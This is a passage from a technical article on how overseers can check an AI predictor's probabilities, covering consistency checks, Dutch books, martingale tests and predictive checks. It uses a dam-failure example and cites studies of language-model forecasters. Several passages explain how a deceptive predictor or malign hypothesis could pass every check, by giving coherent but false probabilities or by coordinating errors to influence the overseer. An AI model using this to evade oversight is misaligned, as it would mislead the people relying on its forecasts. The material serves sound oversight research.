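
In the examples below, F is the event that the dam fails this year, and O is the event that water flows over the top of it this year.

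| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(F) + P(not F) = 1 | 55% that it fails, 60% that it does not |
| Implication | If F implies G, then P(F) ≤ P(G) | 55% that it fails this year, 40% that it fails within five years |
| Conjunction | P(F) + P(O) − 1 ≤ P(F and O) ≤ the smaller of P(F) and P(O) | 55% for F, 10% for O, 20% for both |
| Conditional | P(O) × P(F given O) = P(F and O) | 10% for O, 50% for F if O happens, 8% for both |
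| Expected evidence | P(F) = P(O) × P(F given O) + P(not O) × P(F given not O) | 10% for O, 50% for F if O happens, 5% if it does not, 30% for F overall |

The conditional rule is stricter than the conjunction rule. Given 55% for F and 10% for O, the conjunction rule allows any answer from 0% to 10% for both together. In the table's example, the conditional rule allows only 5%, which is half of 10%. The last rule applies to answers given at one time, and the next section covers how answers should change as evidence arrives.

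### Turning a violation into a profit

One way to measure a violation is to treat each probability as the price of a bet and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that assigns both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election. Suppose the predictor will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a given candidate wins. A trader sells it one ticket on each candidate and collects $1.20. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents.

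A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that this test gives only a yes-or-no answer, because a trader who can make 20 cents can make $20 by betting a hundred times as much. To measure how incoherent the probabilities are, we have to limit the bets.

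Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to one unit:

profit = max over bets b with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the election, the trader does best by betting half a unit against each candidate. The trader loses 0.20 on the winner and gains 0.30 on the loser, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10. The distance to the nearest coherent answers is also 0.10, since each 60% must fall by 10 points to reach 50%. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the size of the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, where the size of a change is the amount by which the most revised answer moves.

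Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not. Moving both candidates from 60% to 50% loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.041. For an event given probability p and its negation given probability q, the formula is

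V = −2 ln( √(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q) )

Answers of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give a V of about 0.057. The logarithm makes the measure more sensitive near 0% and 100%, where ten points can separate a rare event from a fairly common one.

Their other measure, the frequentist metric, allows for random error. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. Its answers would differ slightly from the true probabilities by chance. For an event and its negation, the metric is

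v = |p + q − 1| / √( p(1−p) + q(1−q) + 0.001 )

A pair fails if v exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to an error of 2.58 standard deviations for that imaginary forecaster. This tolerance is necessary because a language model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and that difference alone would be a poor reason to reject it.

### Chess, sports records and bail

Software testers have long compared a program's outputs on related inputs. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed doing this for AI systems whose individual answers people cannot verify, and tried it in three domains.

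The first was chess, which the program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than people do. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, and Leela's scores for the original and changed boards differed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

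These failures were rare, but letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced their number only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Evolving positions to provoke disagreement uncovered up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. An overseer who tests a strong predictor on randomly chosen questions could easily miss its worst inconsistencies.

To test forecasting, the team asked two OpenAI models 380 questions in 1,220 variants. Some were about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. Others tested whether the models' answers followed Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows the share of cases with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

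| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Order over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple checks but not on Bayes' rule. The special instructions improved only the check they targeted. The rise in the last row is weak evidence that the instructions did harm, because it amounts to only five of the 51 groups of questions for Bayes' rule.

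In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then decided again after the researchers altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the record got worse. A separate model predicted whether cases involved a human-rights violation. Rephrasing the fact it paid the most attention to reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

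Fluri and colleagues conclude only that at least one of the inconsistent answers is wrong. The check does not identify which one, and a model that passes may still be wrong.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

A consistency check would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using questions about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes they could later look up. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they generated from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into groups linked by ten rules, including the five above.

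Combining questions at random would produce odd questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. The researchers therefore had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance for rules that involve several events, and kept the top 200 for each rule. They used another model call to reject groups whose detailed wording did not match the intended logic. For example, a supposed negation might use slightly different conditions from the original question.

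The researchers used eight language models as forecasters, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and asked most of these forecasters 5,000 groups of questions. They compared the violations with each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
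|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use the arbitrage measure. With the frequentist metric, the correlations for all ten checks together were 0.85 and 0.66. Checks on conditional questions were the most informative, while the negation check did not predict accuracy on the news questions. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for some of the correlation. But the forecasters' error rates on a general exam correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38), so consistency probably added some information beyond general ability. The comparison involves only about a dozen forecasters, many of them built on the same few models.

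Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 models, including several from 2026. For each stock and day, they gave the model the stock's returns over 60 days and asked 14 questions, one at a time, about the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The profits varied far more than the Brier scores, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

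In one unusually bad case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which is 3.34 points more than their sum. A trader has to split the stake over three bets to exploit this gap, so the guaranteed profit is a third of it, about 0.011.

The same model's coherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its answers less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit tenfold. Chance variation was not the main cause, because 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. When the researchers asked all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence almost vanished.

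That result may explain why reports on frontier models disagree. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored the probabilities that models gave to the possible outcomes of the same event and found that most did very well on simple logical checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting systems commonly violate even elementary rules when they answer each question independently. If an overseer shows the predictor all the related questions at once, the overseer learns whether it can do the arithmetic, but not whether its separate answers come from one set of beliefs.

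### Forcing the answers to agree

If inconsistent answers must contain an error, adjusting them until they agree might make them more accurate. In the election example, this means lowering both candidates' probabilities to 50%. The squared errors were 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, and each becomes 0.25. The total falls from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever of the two candidates wins. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) states the general result, extending earlier work, that moving a set of incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, always improves their total Brier score.

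The guarantee covers only the total error. In the example, the error for the winner rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who cared only about that candidate would be worse off. An overseer usually cares about one question and asks the others only as a check.

Paleka and colleagues built a system, ArbitrageForecaster, that makes this kind of repair. For each question, it writes related questions, puts them all to an ordinary forecaster, and returns the probability that a trader exploiting the inconsistencies would move the price to. It can then repeat the process on its own answers. The researchers ran it on GPT-4o mini. Paleka and colleagues report these results on the news questions:

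| Forecaster | Failed negation checks | Average violation, conditional check | Average violation, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Repaired on negation, four rounds | 9% | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Repaired on expected evidence, four rounds | 53% | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing answers to satisfy the negation rule made them worse on conditional questions and less accurate overall. Repairing them to satisfy the expected-evidence rule improved accuracy and results on most other checks, perhaps because it makes the system consider how another event would affect the one in question. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repair doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. One round of repair with all ten rules also takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49.

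Yuan and colleagues obtained better results in November 2026. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that had access to news. For each question, another model wrote the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events. A smaller model then read all the forecaster's answers and reasoning and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained it both to reduce inconsistency and to match known outcomes.

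On 1,587 new questions, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the kind. Moving the answers directly to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every violation when asked to reconcile the answers, but made the score 4% worse. Without the forecaster's reasoning, the trained model improved the score by 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reconsidering the evidence rather than from making the answers agree.

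Training a model for coherence alone can make it less useful. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model to answer factual questions while penalizing it for every guaranteed profit that a trader could make by betting at its probabilities. In two of four runs, the model became more coherent but performed no better than chance on questions that required chaining facts together. It could do this by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers on known facts largely solved the problem, and eight of ten runs met a stability standard set in advance.

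A predictor that always answers 50% passes the negation and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both should be 25%. This is one reason to use several checks. But no set of consistency checks can detect the problem in the dam example.

### Why the dam predictor passes every check

The predictor's report is a weighted average of the probabilities from two hypotheses, and each hypothesis is coherent by itself. Any such average is coherent too. Let P = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to one. Then:

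- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A, and P(some outcome happens) = Σᵢ wᵢ × 1 = 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = Σᵢ wᵢ[Pᵢ(A) + Pᵢ(B)] = P(A) + P(B).

These are the basic laws of probability, and all the other rules follow from them. The proof doesn't depend on the content of the hypotheses or the size of their weights.

Suppose the ordinary hypothesis gives a 5% chance that water will flow over the dam, and a 20% chance that the dam will fail if it does. The exotic hypothesis puts these chances at 50% and 96%. The overall chances of failure are still 2% under the ordinary hypothesis and 90% under the exotic one, and their weights are still 0.4 and 0.6.

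| Question | Ordinary | Exotic | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the dam fail? | 2% | 90% | 54.8% |
| Will it not fail? | 98% | 10% | 45.2% |
| Will water flow over it? | 5% | 50% | 32.0% |
| Will both happen? | 1% | 48% | 29.2% |
| Will at least one happen? | 6% | 92% | 57.6% |
| If water flows over it, will it fail? | 20% | 96% | 91.25% |

The first two answers add up to 100%. The chance of both events is smaller than the chance of either, and 32% of 91.25% is 29.2%, as the conditional rule requires. A trader would find no Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes money in every outcome, because every bet at those prices has zero expected profit if the probabilities are P.

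The conditional answer uses updated weights. Water flowing over the dam is ten times as likely under the exotic hypothesis, so supposing that it happens raises that hypothesis's weight from 0.6 to about 0.94. If the predictor kept the original weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it would answer 65.6%, and the conditional rule would then give a 21% probability that both events happen, instead of 29.2%. Dragonevskiy notes that averaging coherent probabilities can produce this kind of inconsistency when the probabilities are conditional. The conditional check can therefore show that a predictor combines its hypotheses incorrectly, but not that one of them is exotic.

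The engineer's answers, the simulation's answers and the mixture all pass the checks, so the result would be the same whether the simulation story had a weight of zero, 0.6 or one. The checks also cannot detect a misspecified model, since a model that omits the quarry blasting still assigns coherent probabilities to the events it includes.

### Failures that the logical checks catch

Consistency checks are better at detecting poor approximation. Suppose the predictor's search for hypotheses gets stuck on the simulation when it is asked whether the dam will fail, but misses the simulation when it is asked whether the dam will stand. It would give a 90% chance that the dam fails and a 98% chance that it stands. Paleka and colleagues' measure would be about 1.6, or 160 times their threshold for failure. The overseer would not know which answer to believe, but would have good reason to find out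 more before acting on either.

Consistency checks also reveal when a question's wording changes the weight a model gives a hypothesis. Dragonevskiy shows how this can arise even in a language model that has learned its training text perfectly. For example, one group of writers might assert a claim and an equally common group deny it, with each group using its own style 80% of the time and the other group's style the rest. A perfect predictor would give the claim an 80% chance in one style and 20% in the other, so its answers would be coherent within each style but not across the two. If the simulation hypothesis gained weight only when a question resembled science fiction, rewording the question in an engineer's language would reveal that dependence.

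Dragonevskiy looked for such contradictions in four small models by asking the same questions in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers. With the largest, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a trader could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.064 per unit staked, and more than 0.25 on 13% of the claims. Within a single format, the model's incoherence was close to zero on most types of question. But it gave nearly every answer with extreme confidence, and part of its apparent coherence came from that overconfidence.

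Some kinds of misreporting also make answers inconsistent. Suppose a predictor exaggerates by reporting p²/(p² + (1−p)²) instead of its real belief p. Beliefs of one third and two thirds become 20% and 80%, which still add up to 100%, so it passes the negation check. But if it believes that three outcomes are equally likely and exactly one of them must happen, it reports 20% for each, which adds up to 60% instead of 100%. A predictor could still mislead without being caught this way if it chose a false but coherent set of probabilities and answered every question from it.

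### Answers that break no law but make no sense

The forecasting company FutureSearch looks for a broader kind of inconsistency. Its *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) describes an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These estimates obey the implication rule, since Austria is one of those countries and 7% is less than 8%. But they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria will be among them, which is absurd. FutureSearch suggests raising the 8% a little and lowering the 7% a lot.

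An overseer could sometimes turn this into an ordinary logical check by asking the agent for the conditional probability. If the agent answered 5%, the conditional rule would require 0.4% for Austria instead of 7%. If it answered 87.5%, its answers would pass the check, and only someone with a view about Russia and Austria would object.

FutureSearch's *Does each forecaster hold one world model?* describes an automated version of this check. A reviewing model looks for factors that affect several questions, groups related questions into themes, compares the forecasts with a single view of each theme, and revises those that don't fit. FutureSearch measures inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer changes each forecast.

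FutureSearch applied this method to nine agents, most of them built on different frontier models, that had all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The agents worked from a frozen copy of the web, so FutureSearch could score their forecasts against outcomes that had since become known. The reviewer moved the forecasts of the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by 0.96 points per question, and those of the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. These two were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier score.

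The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* explains that most questions had no related questions to compare, so their forecasts did not change. The forecasts that the reviewer did revise improved by 0.0048 on average. Less consistent agents generally gained more. The gains are small, but 0.003 is roughly the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard.

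The evidence covers nine agents and comes from a company that sells the method. The correlation may also have another explanation. The reviewer is itself a model with its own estimates of what is plausible, so the number of points moved partly measures how far an agent's answers are from those estimates. If the reviewer forecasts well, agents whose answers are further from its estimates will tend to be less accurate, even if their answers are perfectly consistent with each other.

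A reviewer of this kind might reasonably question the dam estimate if the predictor gave 54.8% to this dam and 2% to a dozen similar dams in the same region. But the predictor would produce the same pattern if it had information about a serious crack in this dam, and a reviewer without that information might revise a correct warning down to 2%. A reviewer that accepted the simulation story would leave the 54.8% estimate unchanged.

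FutureSearch argues that forecasts are unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because each would have to be defensible by itself and their errors would have to be coordinated. This is a reasonable assumption about the ordinary mistakes of today's AI agents, but not about a malign hypothesis, whose agents would have good reason to coordinate the errors and could confine them to questions outside the benchmark.

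## Checking how probabilities move as evidence arrives

Consistency checks compare answers that a predictor gives at one time. An overseer can also compare the predictor's answers before and after new data arrive. The overseer can do this before knowing whether the dam fails, because the laws of probability limit how a reported probability can change in response to evidence.

### Today's probability as an average of tomorrow's

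Let F be the event that the dam fails this year, and let x stand for a possible result of the next observation. Exactly one result will occur, so the probability of F is the sum of the probabilities of F occurring together with each result:

P(F) = Σₓ P(F and x) = Σₓ P(x) P(F | x)

The first equality is the law of total probability, and the second is the definition of conditional probability. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule will report P(F | x) once it has seen x, so its current report must equal the average of its possible next reports, weighted by the probability it now gives to each result x. This is the martingale property, which has the same form as the expected-evidence rule but applies to reports made at different times.

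Suppose engineers have just installed an alarm at the dam. Under the ordinary hypothesis, electrical faults set it off in a given week with probability 0.1, whatever the dam's condition. Under the exotic hypothesis, the simulation's builders sound it with probability 0.5, whether or not they have planned a failure.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's probability of this result | 34% | 66% |
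| Weight of the ordinary hypothesis afterwards | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Weight of the exotic hypothesis afterwards | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Reported chance of failure afterwards | 79.6% | 42.0% |

The average of the two later reports is 0.34 × 79.6% + 0.66 × 42.0% = 54.8%, the same as the current report. A fall is more likely than a rise, but a rise would be about twice as large, so the two balance out.

To turn this into a test, the overseer can:

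1. Ask for the probability of failure.
2. Ask for the probability of each possible result of the next observation.
3. In separate sessions, add each result to the data and ask for the probability of failure again.
4. Average the later answers, using the probabilities from step 2, and compare the average with the first answer.

A predictor that raised its estimate after an alarm but didn't lower it after a quiet week might answer 90% after an alarm and 54.8% after none. The average would be 66.8%, which is 12 points too high. If there are too many possible results to list, the predictor can generate the next observations, and the overseer can average over many of these continuations. Statisticians also use simulated continuations to compute p-values, which the next section covers.

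The averaging test can miss updates of the wrong size, because an excessive rise can cancel out an excessive fall. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how language models revise their beliefs, uses a stricter test. The model states the probability of the event, the probability of the evidence, and the probability of the evidence both if the event happens and if it does not. *BASIL* then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should answer after seeing the evidence.

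### Data whose order does not matter

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every ordering of the same results has the same probability. Coin flips are exchangeable, but water levels on successive days usually aren't, because a rising river supports different predictions from a falling one.

If the dam's alarm behaves independently each week under each hypothesis, the predictor should give the same probability to an alarm followed by a quiet week as to a quiet week followed by an alarm. Both orders have a probability of 18.6%, and the reported chance of failure afterwards is 73.0% for both. A predictor that reported a higher chance of failure when the alarm came last would be reacting to the order of the data.

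The overseer can test whether the order of the evidence affects the AI's estimates by shuffling the data and asking again. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) did this with language models trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, using 50 random orders for each prediction. The predictions barely changed when the trials were independent, but they did change, as they should have, in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise found that their trained flight recommender's beliefs did not depend on the order of the evidence.

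The two tests are related because a predictor that treats its data as exchangeable must also satisfy the martingale property when predicting later observations. By de Finetti's theorem, it must also predict as if it were averaging over hypotheses under which the observations are independent. Researchers can therefore check whether a language model behaves as if it were averaging in this way, without looking inside it.

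### Whether language models pass

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether models follow Bayes' rule when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. In its example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a company asks a language model to fill in the rest one by one. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the model's average prediction should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. If the average drifts, the model has changed its prediction merely by reading its own output.

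Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, and compared their continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, but the models failed more often when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that the way language models learn from data in a prompt is not Bayesian.

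Long continuations are a demanding test, because a model that has a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but ask how much accuracy they cost. After 256 observations, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a log loss only 0.020 bits per prediction above the Bayesian ideal for two-way outcomes, and 0.039 bits above it for four-way outcomes. (The researchers had blended 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's predictions to avoid probabilities near zero.)

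They also traced much of the order effect to the position labels that mark where each word stands in a model's prompt. Restarting those labels for every example reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21. Small networks trained without any position labels showed practically no variation. An order effect can therefore have a mundane cause unrelated to the model's hypotheses.

These results are consistent with those of Falck and colleagues, because order can still have noticeable effects when the average loss is small. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how far predictions from different orders can typically differ for a given loss. At a loss of 0.020 bits, the limit is about 17 percentage points for a yes-or-no question. A difference that large could change an overseer's decision about a reservoir.

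In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues had found more trouble in longer continuations, but their task asked for new data rather than repeated answers to a fixed question.

The settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% after a long run of its own answers. Starting the run with five independently generated answers restored its accuracy to 78% but made its calibration worse.

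### Stubborn or too easily moved

Researchers have also applied the martingale property to many questions at once. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to a model's changes in belief:

change in belief = β₁ × initial belief + β₀ + random error

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 80% moves 5 points further upward, on average, than one that starts at 30%.

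The team tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. A separate model estimated the belief expressed at each step of the written reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive slopes. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. On forecasting questions, models with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

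Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to be in the best combination. The slopes were negative, so the models tended to overreact to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

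Measurement error could have caused a negative slope by itself. If an estimate of a model's belief is too high by chance, the next estimate will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. Akke and colleagues simulated an agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, and with noisy measurements its slope was −0.035. They removed the bias by using the previous step's belief, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the next change, and the slope became 0.002. The real models still overreacted after this correction. He and colleagues did not correct for measurement error, but it would have pushed their slopes down, so it cannot explain the positive ones.

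Akke and colleagues suggest that models become more entrenched in their beliefs when they reason without new data and overreact when data arrive. This fits the designs of the two studies, because He and colleagues studied reasoning without a search for outside evidence. It also fits an example in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), in which a model that had strongly believed a claim lowered its probability to 51% when given 25 facts for the claim and 25 against. An explicit Bayesian calculation from the model's earlier belief gave 74%.

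Other studies found better updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on identifying made-up proteins, with every relevant probability stated in the prompt. The models updated poorly without step-by-step reasoning and almost perfectly with it. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results when it could not run code, but came close to the right answer when it could. Current models can therefore apply Bayes' rule well when they are given the probabilities. The overreaction that Akke and colleagues found arose in problems where the models had to judge for themselves how strong each piece of evidence was.

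The martingale property concerns the results that the predictor expects, which may differ from the results that tend to occur. If the dam is real, the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.34, so the average next report is 0.1 × 79.6% + 0.9 × 42.0%, or 45.8%. Someone who knew the true alarm rate could predict a fall of nine points, even though the predictor follows Bayes' rule. A nonzero slope on real data can therefore come from bad updating or from wrong beliefs about what evidence to expect.

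An overseer can separate these causes by running the test both with the predictor's own probabilities for the next results and with real outcomes. If the reports balance in the first test but drift in one direction across many real cases, the predictor's hypotheses or their weights are probably wrong. Betting tests, covered in the section on scoring, use real outcomes in a similar way.

### Interpreting a failure or a pass

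When a predictor clearly fails the averaging test, its reports do not come from one stable set of beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully coherent, so failing the test does not mean that the predictor is lying. *Position* (2026) warns that the test can also be sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so an overseer should repeat it with several wordings before drawing conclusions.

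An estimate can pass this test and still rest on an exotic hypothesis, because any mixture updated by Bayes' rule has the martingale property, whatever weights it gives its hypotheses. A predictor that always answered 54.8% would also pass, despite having learned nothing. Kim and colleagues trained their models to reduce drift and note that this training stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

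### Evidence that should not matter

The size of an update can show how much evidence a probability estimate rests on, which the estimate alone does not. Suppose two people each toss an unfamiliar coin and start out regarding every possible bias as equally likely. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, so both give a 50% chance of heads next time. Another head raises the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to only 51%.

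In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this effect to measure how strongly the estimates of nine openly available models resist new evidence. They showed each model either a list of 64 coin flips or a summary of the counts, then added new flips and measured how far its estimate moved. Both versions contain the same evidence, so each should count as 64 observations. Judging by how far the estimates moved, the list counted as 20 to 53 observations, depending on the model, and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, both versions counted as 58 to 67.

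In the dam example, the predictor's response to the alarm shows that it is considering more than the ordinary hypothesis. The alarm has no bearing on failure under either hypothesis, so an engineer who considered only the ordinary one would report 2% whether or not it sounded. The predictor's report differs by almost 38 points depending on whether the alarm sounds, because the alarm changes the weights of the hypotheses. An overseer could test for this by choosing evidence that engineers agree is irrelevant and comparing the predictor's answers under each result. Asking *BASIL*'s questions would expose the same link. The predictor would give the alarm a 49% chance of sounding if the dam is going to fail and 15% if it isn't, while the engineer would answer 10% to both.

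A large movement is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that an exotic hypothesis caused it. The predictor may be accounting for the fact that the alarm responds to real vibrations, or it may be sensitive to extra text, as GPT-OSS-120B was to a remark about a phone battery. Li and colleagues controlled for extra text in one experiment by inserting a neutral passage about a town library. An overseer could do the same and look for movement well beyond what such passages cause.

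If the hypotheses assign the alarm different probabilities, more data can also settle which one is right. After five straight weeks without an alarm, the exotic hypothesis would have a weight of about 0.07, and the predictor would report 8.5%. But if the simulation's builders copied the ordinary alarm rate of 0.1, the weights would not change, and the predictor would report 54.8% with or without an alarm. Agents who wanted to influence the overseer would have good reason to copy that rate.

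An estimate that doesn't move can also be a sign of a wrong model. If a predictor leaves its estimate at 2% after receiving a report that a quarry has begun blasting beside the dam, its model probably omits that danger. The overseer can run this test before any blasting starts by adding an invented report to the data, but only if someone has already thought of the quarry as a possible danger.

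## Comparing simulated data with real data

A predictor can update correctly on the evidence it expects but be wrong about which evidence to expect. Predictive checks test its expectations against real data. The overseer uses the fitted model to simulate many datasets, then looks for differences between these and the real dataset. If a model of the dam produces decades of smooth seasonal water levels but the real record has sudden surges, the model fails to account for the surges.

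*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) lists these checks among the few diagnostics that can reveal a wrong simulator, but notes that passing one is not enough to show that the results are right.

### The posterior predictive check

The statistician Donald Rubin described the standard version in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended it in 1996. It has four steps:

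1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior, so that one with a weight of 0.6 comes up 60% of the time.
2. Use that hypothesis to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute a statistic, which is a number that summarizes one feature of a dataset, such as the highest water level.
4. Repeat these steps many times and find where the real dataset's value falls among the simulated ones.

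The usual summary is a p-value:

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

Here y is the real data, y_rep is a simulated dataset, and T is the statistic. If only 3 of 1,000 simulated records reach the highest level in the real record, p is 0.003, and the model rarely produces floods as large as the largest real one. A p-value close to one is also a warning, because nearly all the simulated records then reach that level. The 1996 extension lets the statistic depend on the hypothesis drawn in step 1 as well as on the data. The statistic could then be, for example, the average squared gap between the data and that hypothesis's predictions.

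Dax and colleagues note that a low p-value can mean either that the model cannot produce such data or that the computer has approximated the posterior badly. Simulation-based calibration, the test of computation described in the first section, can help distinguish the two.

### Why the statistic matters

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. A fair coin gives at least ten heads in 20 tosses with probability 0.59, so a check on the number of heads finds nothing unusual.

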